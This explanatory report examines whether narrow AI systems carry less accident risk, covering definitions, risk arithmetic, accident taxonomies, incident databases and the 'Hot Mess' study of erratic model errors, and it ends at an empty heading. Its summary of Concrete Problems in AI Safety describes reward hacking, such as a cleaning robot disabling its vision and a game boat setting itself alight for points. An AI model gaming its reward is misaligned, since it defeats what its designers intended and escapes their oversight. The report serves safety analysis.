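# Whether narrow AI systems carry less accident risk, and how generalisation weakens that assumption

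## The claim and its terms

Narrow AI usually means a system that does one task or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess, flagging suspicious card payments or steering a car along mapped streets. General-purpose AI handles a wide range of distinct tasks. The best-known examples are chatbots that run on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people who build, buy or regulate these systems assume narrow ones are safer, because a system that does one task seems easier to check and its mistakes seem likely to stay small.

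Generalisation complicates this assumption. The term refers to how a trained model handles inputs or tasks that were not among its training examples. A system may generalise too little and fail when it encounters unfamiliar streets or patients. It may also generalise further than anyone planned, so that a product sold for one job can do many others.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) rate failures of narrow AI as moderate, at the same level as failures of cybersecurity. They consider the damage from a cybersecurity failure tolerable in most cases: someone loses money or privacy, or "maybe somebody loses their life". They put failures of general AI in a different class, because a single failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe "without a chance for recovery" and leave nobody able to learn from it. They add that narrow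 systems could deliver most of the conceivable benefits of AI.

Part of their case is that a general AI is a superset of all narrow AIs, so it should show every failure that narrow AIs show, plus new ones that arise when abilities combine. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a longer list of possible failures does not establish how often each will happen, and a system that can do a hundred tasks need not do each of them as badly as the specialist does. The contrast between the chess computers and spam filters of 2016 and a superintelligence also leaves out the general-purpose models now in daily use, which fall between the two.

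Their own timeline of failures, which excludes hacking and other intentional causes, only partly fits the word "moderate". Many entries are trivial, such as the phone assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began calling its user Ambulance. But the list also includes a robot that killed a man in a car factory, a Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, and trading software that they blame for the flash crash of 2010. Each of these systems performed a single task. The timeline is better read as a set of illustrations than as data, because its entries rest largely on press reports and encyclopaedia articles, and because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI. Still, the early-warning system is enough to show that a small range of tasks does not by itself limit the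 harm.

### Four senses of "narrow"

Much of the confusion comes from running together the model and the system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model with its software, tools, permissions, users and setting. In the example given by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A broad model can sit inside a tightly restricted system, and a modest model can sit at the controls of something dangerous. So "narrow" may mean any of four things:

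- Narrow in training: the developer built or trained the model for one task.
- Narrow in ability: the model can do only that task, whatever anyone asks of it.
- Narrow in use: the deployer permits one use, and enforces this with instructions, filters, a contract or a licence.
- Narrow in means: the system has few ways of acting on the world. It prints a score, say, and a person decides what to do about it.

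Published definitions mix these senses of narrowness. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker define it by ability. They call a system domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without significant redesign. For example, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot sort mail. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general AI, defines narrow AI as trained for a specific task or family of tasks and as lacking transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one body of data for another task. This definition combines training and ability, as if narrow training guaranteed narrow ability.

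Such definitions rarely include a system's means of acting, though these matter a good deal for accidents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents (systems that take actions towards a goal) by four separate dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment. A financial adviser that only recommends trades may have the same knowledge of markets as one that executes trades worth millions, but it has far less efficacy. They note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where it operates.

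*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists further traits that have little to do with breadth. One is whether the system has actuators, such as a robotic hand or access to a car's steering. Another is whether an operator can halt or correct it while it runs. A third is whether people rely on it to prevent harm, so that it can hurt someone by doing nothing. A single-task controller on an electricity grid could score badly on all of these.

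### Four cases

A chess program is the standard example of a narrow system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses chess to illustrate a narrow domain. Developers build the program for chess, it can do nothing else, people use it for nothing else, and its only output is a move. A system that performs several tasks can also be classed as narrow. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) puts AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, in this category because it learned through millions of games against itself and does not carry its skill from one game to another.

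The driverless taxi is harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and therefore leaves them out of its scope. The label fits the taxi's training, ability and use well enough, since it only drives. It does not fit the taxi's means of acting, because the taxi is a heavy vehicle moving among pedestrians. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining the size of its impact with the kind of environment it works in. The environment may be simulated, physical or "mediated", where a person has to act on the output before anything happens. Tightly constrained action in the physical world gets E.3, the same score as complete control over a simulation, such as a chessboard. They offer the scores as rough heuristics, but the ordering is sensible.

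Sources differ on whether protein-structure models are narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 2021 version of AlphaFold as superhuman at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. *Keep the Future Human* lists AlphaFold as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models of this family as general-purpose because people can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides. This difference is partly due to versions, since the report's table of examples lists the later AlphaFold 3, which handles more kinds of molecule. But the report's reasoning also covers models trained only to predict protein structure. Training on one task produced abilities at several, so whether one calls the result narrow depends on whether one goes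 by the developer's aim or the model's abilities.

The customer-service bot is the opposite case to the protein model. One company designs it, and another company's general-purpose system powers it. The bot might be permitted only to answer questions about parcels, but the underlying model can also write software or discuss medication, and only instructions and filters prevent customers from using those abilities. The bot is not domain-specific by the 2016 test, since moving it to another domain may take only new instructions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the international report, counted a system as general-purpose even if it ran on a specialised model, as long as that model was derived from a general-purpose one.

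| Case | Training | Ability | Permitted use | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | One game | One game | One game | A move on a board |
| Driverless taxi | Driving | Driving | Rides under stated conditions | A vehicle on public roads |
| Protein-structure model | Structure prediction | Several tasks in one domain | Open-ended research | A prediction that scientists then use |
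| Customer-service bot | Very broad | Very broad | One firm's customer queries | Text alone, or refunds and account changes if it has the tools |

### Generality as a quantity

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), who favour specialised systems for their robustness and security, show in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that there is no agreed definition of "one task", although the table relies on one. Suppose a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages. The use case could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", which is all the model does at the lowest level. The model looks very general under the first description and single-purpose under the last, though by the first standard a routine encryption algorithm would be even more general. They also mention a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied general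 intelligence to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that measure, BlackRock's trading platform Aladdin would be more general than any language model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. For accidents, this is an improvement because it focuses on what the public can cause the system to do rather than on what the developer intended. The difficulty remains, though, because a language model may offer outsiders a single function, which takes in text and returns text, and still accept almost any request. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some functions are more general than others and that the definition is not fully rigorous.

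Breadth is also separate from skill. A widely cited scheme by Morris and co-authors, quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), distinguishes performance (how well a system does a given task, compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a set level). The scheme therefore allows a category called "Superhuman Narrow AI", and the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish there. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two categories for breadth are too few and propose five levels.

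Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, replace the contrast between narrow and general with three measurable quantities: capability, generality and control. They borrow a curve from the psychology of testing that plots an agent's chance of success against task difficulty, so it falls as tasks get harder. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is the steepness of its fall. If two agents have equal capability, the one with the steeper curve is more general because it solves nearly every task up to some level of difficulty, while the other misses some easy tasks and manages some hard ones.

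"Control" here measures how deliberate and predictable the agent's own behaviour is, not how much control humans have over it. It is the average of *H*max − *H* over the environments in which the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ that the evaluator picks. *H* is the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the states the agent is likely to pass through, and *H*max is the largest value *H* could take.

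Their example is a grid where an agent must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits that the agent cannot leave, and risk is the probability of falling into one. A grid's difficulty is one minus the probability that a random walker would succeed on it. An agent that reaches the goal only when it is close by is general but not very capable. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because it was usually there in training, is a specialist. They argue that higher control should lower risk, since an agent that keeps to its successful path falls into fewer pits. They reason from definitions on a toy problem and leave experiments to later work.

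The exercise partly supports and partly weakens the claim that narrow systems are safer. A more general system has more tasks to cover, so a safety guarantee takes longer to construct. But it is also more predictable, because one can expect it to handle every easy task. The specialist on the grid fails an easy task just one square below the region it knows. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also observe that very low capability is a hazard, because an incompetent system does not fulfil its duties. However, they use "generality" to mean evenness across levels of difficulty, and they admit that this does not capture performance in wildly different fields, which is what most people mean by the word.

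### Accident, misuse and structural harm

In this report, an accident is serious harm caused by an AI system and not intended by its developer, deployer or user. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian because it fails to recognise her, that is an accident. If someone tampers with the taxi to run her down, that is misuse. If driverless taxis put a city's drivers out of work, the harm is structural, because no taxi has malfunctioned and no one has misused one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, where systemic risks are those that come from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

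Careless use is a borderline case. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set it aside, along with malicious use, because in both cases the system itself may be working correctly. The definition above includes it. A clinic employee who asks a billing bot a dosing question intends no harm, and if a wrong answer injures a patient, that is an accident whoever is to blame. Excluding careless use would make narrow systems look safer by leaving out the accidents that happen when people use them for tasks they weren't designed for.

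Accident risk has three factors. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful failure per use, *N* the exposure (the number of uses, or of miles, patients or hours), and *h* the average harm per failure. Expected harm over a period is then

*R* = *p* × *N* × *h*.

"Lower risk" can mean less harm per use or less harm in total. Suppose people use a specialised system two billion times a year and it fails once in a million uses, while they use a general system a million times a year and it fails once in ten thousand. The specialised system is a hundred times safer per use, but it fails 2,000 times a year and the general one fails 100 times. If each failure does equal harm, the specialised system does twenty times as much harm in total. A patient deciding whether to accept one scan cares about the risk per use, but a regulator may care more about the total.

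Exposure also lends some support to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's maxim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows for any *p* above zero. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63 per cent. When many uses share one flaw, failures are not independent and may happen together.

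The worst case is also a separate matter, and an average can hide it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, warns that a change that lowers average accuracy only slightly can still be harmful if the loss falls on rare, severe cases, and it recommends evaluating safety by consequence as well as by frequency. The 2016 claim is mainly about the worst case, while the everyday assumption that a single-task tool is safer seems mostly about the chance of failure per use. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

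### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for expecting fewer or milder accidents from a narrow system rests on five premises:

1. The task can be tested. Someone can state what the system should do and check that it does so across the cases that matter.
2. Conditions of use stay as they were in testing.
3. People use the system only for its task.
4. The system can do only its task.
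5. Its failures do limited harm.

The senses of "narrow" support different premises. Restricted use is the premise that people keep to the task, and restricted ability is the premise that the system can do nothing else. Restricted means of acting support the premise of limited harm. Narrow training, which developers can most readily vouch for, helps with testing but doesn't guarantee any of the other premises. None of the four senses affects whether conditions stay stable. For the chess program, all five premises hold almost trivially. For the taxi, stable conditions and limited harm are the hardest premises to satisfy. The customer-service bot doesn't meet the premise about ability, so the restriction on its use must also make up for that.

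The conclusion is also comparative, but the premises describe only the narrow system. Even if all the premises hold, a general-purpose model might make fewer errors on the same task. Which system carries less accident risk would then depend on what else the general-purpose model can do and what it is connected to.

None of the five premises covers exposure. The first four bear mainly on the chance of failure per use and the fifth on the harm per failure, so together they support a claim about risk per use and perhaps one about the worst case. They don't limit total risk, because a company could satisfy all five and still have ten times as many accidents by finding ten times as many customers.

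## Kinds of AI accident and what incident records show

Limiting an AI system to a fixed task greatly reduces accidents from some causes but does nothing to prevent accidents from others. Some researchers have classified these causes by reasoning about how machine learning can go wrong, while others have started from reports of cases where it did.

### Failures and their causes

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a three-part scheme from DeepMind's safety team. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system follows a rule that differs from what its designer wanted. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

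They illustrate the scheme with twelve invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real events, and nearly every one involves a system with a single job. In the robustness example, a firm gives its driverless taxis a face detector so that they brake for pedestrians. The detector works on the test range, but when city buses start to carry posters of Bruce Springsteen, the taxis stop short beside them and cause thousands of collisions. In a specification example, software that starts and stops power plants to follow electricity prices wears out dozens of turbines in a heatwave because its formula leaves out wear and tear. In an assurance example, an ambulance-routing program sends a whole city's calls to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day, and the dispatchers who notice assume there must be a reason. Invented cases can't show how often such failures happen, but these do show that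 none of the three kinds requires broad ability.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, trace accidents back to the step in design or training that went wrong. Their definition covers harm from poor design and leaves out harm from careless users. They describe five problems with the help of a fictional office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, and its objective mentions only the mess.
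- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its trainers can't afford to check every item.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

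Of the five problems, side effects are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that narrow systems are safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering only one task in effect gives no weight to anything else. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and narrowing the task doesn't supply those constraints. Training on a broader range of tasks might even help. They suggest that side effects are more alike across tasks than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so a system might learn what to avoid from many tasks and apply that to a new one. This was a research proposal without results, but it runs against the usual assumption that narrower systems are safer.

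They also consider limiting a robot's "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. However, a system with very few possible actions can score low on this measure and still do enormous damage with one of them. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives its operator only two options, to press or not to press, so it counts as a single bit of empowerment.

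Limited ability offers more protection against reward hacking, because an agent may need to be fairly sophisticated to game its reward in a dangerous way. Simple agents do game their rewards, though. Arnold and Toner mention a boat that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, which was harmless because it happened in a video game.

### Normal accidents

Both schemes look for a fault in the AI system, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents have no single faulty part. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI. Perrow was concerned with systems that combine complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways the operators can't follow, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought such systems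 would eventually produce them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion.

Williams and Yampolskiy give an early example from automatic control. An adaptive controller adjusts its model of the plant it runs, using the plant's signals. During a long quiet period, these signals carry too little information to determine the model's settings, so the settings drift. The controller then suddenly makes the plant oscillate, which produces informative signals again. The controller corrects its model, and the plant settles. Engineers called this "bursting". Designers could not foresee it because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant. A thermostat also has one job but does not burst, so the added hazard came from the controller's more complex mechanism, not from the number of tasks.

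The main objection to Perrow comes from high reliability theory, which is based on the observation that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. They use redundancy, constant training and a culture of watching for trouble. Williams and Yampolskiy report a reconciliation of the two theories, in which an accident doesn't matter in practice if it is inevitable only over a span longer than the system's life. But a good record also makes staff complacent. Daily practice drifts away from written procedure, and staff are unprepared when the system suddenly requires close coordination. On this reading, Perrow's theory describes conditions that make accidents more likely but not inevitable.

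The theory applies to the whole system that contains an AI component, such as a power grid or a hospital. Adding a single-task component to a power grid makes the grid more complicated. Arnold and Toner list five risk factors for severe accidents, and breadth of ability is not among them: competitive pressure, system complexity, operation too fast for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model. However, Williams and Yampolskiy hold that broadening the role of AI components makes a system harder to understand, which counts in favour of narrow components.

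The table combines the three schemes. The judgements in it follow from the definitions, and nobody appears to have measured them.

| Kind of accident | Effect of a fixed task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness failure, including distributional shift | Reduces it | There are fewer kinds of input to cover, but the world can still change after testing |
| Specification failure: side effects | Leaves it | A one-task objective omits everything outside the task |
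| Specification failure: reward hacking | Reduces it | A less capable system finds fewer ways to game its objective |
| Scalable oversight | Reduces it | Many fixed tasks have answers that someone can check cheaply |
| Unsafe exploration | Leaves it | It ends when the developer stops the system from learning in use, which is possible for broad models too |
| Assurance failure | Reduces it in part | Operators know what normal output looks like, but a reliable tool also invites blind trust |
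| Normal accident | Leaves it | The cause lies in how the parts of the larger system interact |

Limiting a system to a fixed task does not completely remove any of these. Narrow ability does rule out one kind of accident, in which someone gives a system a job it was never meant for and it produces an answer anyway, but neither scheme has a separate category for it.

### Six mechanisms from real cases

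Accident categories derived from reasoning do not show which failures are common in practice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), also published by CSET, drew on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that had collected reports of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since it opened in November 2020.

Her study had two stages. In the first, she examined more than 200 incidents that CSET had already classified, looking for patterns in the chain of events from deployment to harm. CSET's framework counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. She identified six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse by the user, and attacks on the system. The other three are unintentional. AI failure covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Failure of human oversight occurs when the people who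 should catch an error don't. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but in a setting that doesn't suit it.

The first set of incidents was not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. In the second stage Hoffmann therefore drew 200 incidents at random and sorted them by mechanism. All six mechanisms still applied. AI failure was by far the most common and played a part in 89 incidents, or about 45 per cent. The figure for the whole database could plausibly be seven percentage points higher or lower, given the sample size. One incident can involve several mechanisms. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

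One of her examples of AI failure comes from Arkansas. A state programme paid for home care for people with disabilities, and an algorithm set each person's weekly hours from the answers to a health questionnaire. When the state introduced it, many people whose health had not changed lost a large part of their care. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A narrow, fixed task like this makes it feasible to test the software against a few dozen patient files, but the deployer still has to do the testing, and apparently nobody did so adequately here.

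Hoffmann's main example of failed oversight concerns an English test that immigrants could take to qualify for a UK visa. ETS, the company that ran the test, used voice recognition to detect people who sat it for others. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two ETS employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but the reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and marked the rest as questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas based on these findings and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, along with anchoring on the machine's first answer.

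This case also bears on a common argument for systems with few means of acting. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". The voice software could mark a recording but had no power over anyone's visa, and two people stood between each mark and any consequence. Thousands of people were still harmed because those intermediaries, and then a government, acted on what the software marked.

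Integration harm lies on the border between accidents and structural harm. Chicago police installed a system that listens for gunfire. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, and that officers responded more slowly to emergency calls as a result. A test of how well the system recognises gunshots would not have revealed this effect.

### What the records can support

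Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that how models are designed, tested and deployed matters more. She is arguing against policy that uses a model's computing power as a proxy for its danger. Her cases are enough to support that argument, because a rule that covered only the largest models would have missed both Arkansas and the visa tests.

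Incident records are much weaker evidence on whether narrow systems are safer. Hoffmann uses the word "correlates" but reports no coefficient and does not score the systems by capability. Her evidence is that many of the cases she describes involved specialised, single-purpose systems. Capability is also different from breadth. She notes, too, that outsiders often can't tell which model is behind an incident.

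The larger problem is the missing denominator. Let *n* be the number of recorded accidents for one type of system, *N* the number of uses and *q* the share of accidents that journalists report. Then the chance of an accident per use is

*p* = *n* / (*N* × *q*).

An incident database provides *n* and nothing else. The invented figures below show how far this can mislead.

| | Single-purpose scan reader | General-purpose assistant |
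|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 50 million | 1 million |
| Accidents | 500 | 40 |
| Accidents per 100,000 uses | 1 | 4 |
| Share that journalists report | 2% | 50% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 20 |

As in the earlier example, the specialised scan reader has more accidents in total, but the general assistant has more accidents per use. The assistant also has twice as many database entries, but this matches its higher accident rate only by chance. If journalists lost interest in chatbots and reported 10 per cent of their accidents, the assistant would have four entries and the scan reader would have ten, although neither system had changed.

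Real records are probably distorted in both directions. Single-purpose systems have been in use for longer, which adds entries for them even if they are safe. COMPAS, another of Hoffmann's cases, is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It scored more than 18,000 people in 2013 and 2014 in the data that the news organisation ProPublica analysed. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. However, the database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. Journalists can easily write about a chatbot that says something appalling, but it may take a lawsuit to uncover a care formula that quietly cuts hours.

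The records show that a system with one task can cause serious accidents, but they don't establish the common claim that it causes fewer per use than a more general system. Testing that claim would require records of both use and harm for the two types of system doing comparable work. Hoffmann calls for mandatory incident reporting with details of the system involved, which would improve *n* and *q*, but someone would still have to collect *N*.

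### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors review each entry, so the records are fairly reliable, but they lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

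By about September 2026, the OECD monitor listed roughly 17,600 entries, but these include "hazards" as well as incidents. One entry from that month covers a public warning by China's minister of state security about foreign uses of AI. According to the entry, no direct harm had occurred.

In a survey of business leaders in the same Stanford volume, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Stanford HAI does not break these answers down by type of system, and companies may not notice or admit every failure. Still, press counts rose by half while the share of firms reporting incidents stayed level, so some of the rise in press counts may come from heavier use or closer attention.

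The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, which uses a language model to classify the whole AI Incident Database, comes closest to splitting incidents by type of system. It attributes around half of reported incidents to systems built to generate video, voices or images, a number that has risen sharply since 2022. It groups systems by purpose, so it doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones. The same category can include an application that only swaps faces in videos, which is narrow by most definitions, and the image generator in a chatbot, which is part of a general-purpose system.

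Many of these cases are not accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the database in 2021, when it held 92 incidents, and judged that eight involved some malicious intent. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tagged 51 per cent of incidents as intentional. The AI Incident Database's round-up for November 2025 to January 2026 prominently featured impersonation scams and non-consensual sexual images. Hoffmann's sample has a lower share of deliberate harm, with most incidents coming from unintentional mechanisms. Part of the gap may be because she treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

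This shift makes trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That proportion can fall because other kinds of incident increase, even if AI systems become no more reliable. For example, if capability and robustness failures held steady at 60 a year while fraud and fakes raised the total from 100 to 360, the failures' share would fall from 60 to 17 per cent.

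Comparing the severity of accidents is harder still. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is conventionally called "fair". Several language models agreed with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion at least as well as the reviewers had first agreed with each other. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but if trained readers disagree this much about severity, we can't tell from current records whether general systems have worse accidents than narrow ones.

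### Erratic and systematic failure

Incident records cover past failures, and most of the systems in them do short tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how models will fail as they take on longer and harder work. A model might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal. They expect more failures of the second kind, which they compare to industrial accidents. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

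To measure this, they gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30. If it picks the same wrong answer each time, the error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers scatter, the error is variance. The two parts add up:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 (every mistake is consistent) to 1 (every mistake is erratic). The researchers measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about risky AI behaviour. They also trained small models on a toy mathematical task.

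The clearest result was that the erratic share of a model's errors grew the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Because harder questions also take longer, the attempts at each question were split into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more erratic, although its accuracy was about the same. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but this is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

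The results for model size are mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. In the toy task, where models imitated a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical bowl, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 40 per cent. A better model with a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5 has a total error of only 2, but its incoherence is 75 per cent, which makes it more of a "hot mess".

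This is central to RobertM's criticism in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM objects that the paper shifts from this technical ratio to the everyday meaning of "incoherent", and that its predictions about far more capable systems do not follow from the experiments. He also reads the results on model size differently, arguing that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments, and that in the Gemma 3 family incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

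In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply. They revised the blog post to say throughout that they measure only the make-up of errors. They defended the paper itself, saying that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of three settings. However, one of those is the toy task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by impression. The finding on length has much better support than the finding on size.

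Even the finding on length has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can justify more. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Splitting the attempts at each question in half does not rule this out.

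The study is at most suggestive about how narrow systems compare, because it tested general-purpose models and no specialised products. But the small models in the toy task were trained only on that task, and their errors still grew more erratic with each step. This suggests that the length of a task matters more than the range of tasks a system can do. Many single-purpose tools avoid the problem because they give one short answer, often the same one each time for the same input. When the answer never varies, the errors are pure bias by this measure. The Arkansas formula, for example, made the same mistake for everyone with the same condition. Such errors are easier to find by testing, but they recur in every case they apply to until someone finds them.

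Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the two-way division misses a third kind of failure, in which a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its output gradually departs from reality. The objection is partly fair, because such drift would count as bias only if someone kept the correct answers up to date, and benchmarks aren't updated in this way. Kinne has an interest in the point, since she founded a company with a method for detecting this kind of drift. She cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 medical AI devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation and devices without clinical trials were over-represented. Recalls this early seem more simply explained by inadequate initial testing than by slow drift. Devices of this kind are also typically built for one clinical job.

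## Why a fixed task is easier to test and contain

When a system has one task, its developers can define a correct result in advance and then count how often the system produces one. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that building a narrow system forces developers to do this. A team that trains a face-matching tool for the police has to define a match, collect pairs of photographs with known answers, and choose a measure of error to reduce in training. By the time the tool works, the team can calculate its error rate and break it down by age or ethnicity. A study of one force's tool also provides evidence about tools that do the same job elsewhere.

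Nobody has to act on these numbers. Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, and Arkansas apparently didn't test its care formula properly, even though it could have. A fixed standard may also be the wrong one, but people can dispute it more easily once it is written down. For example, software that predicts reoffending learns from recorded offences, and the police don't record every offence.

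### Conditions and hazards

Engineers have to specify the conditions of use as well as the task. The conditions they design and test a system for are called its operational design domain. For a driverless car, these include road layout, speed limits and weather. Testers use the domain to decide which situations to sample, and operators use it to decide when the car must stop or stay in the depot.

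McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how safety engineers then look for hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. One example is a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers can approach this hazard in several ways:

- A hazard and operability study goes through the pump's intended functions and asks how each could deviate, for instance by delivering too much, too little or nothing.
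- A fault tree starts from the wrong rate and works down to the basic faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor.
- A failure modes and effects analysis works upwards, from each way a part can fail to the effect on the whole system.

Where a single fault could cause the hazard, the engineers add a safeguard. If the valve sticks on one day in 1,000 and an independent alarm fails equally often, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. They fail together more often if a common cause, such as a flood, can disable both. The engineers then write a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

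Each of these steps depends on knowing how the system will be used. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Even a simple part is hard to analyse without knowing how it will be used. One of the group advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

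A general-purpose model makes this difficulty much greater, because its developer can't list the products that other companies will build with it. But the analysis isn't easy even when the use is defined. McDermid and colleagues admit that engineers are struggling to adapt their methods quickly enough for AI vision in self-driving vehicles.

### What a clean test record proves

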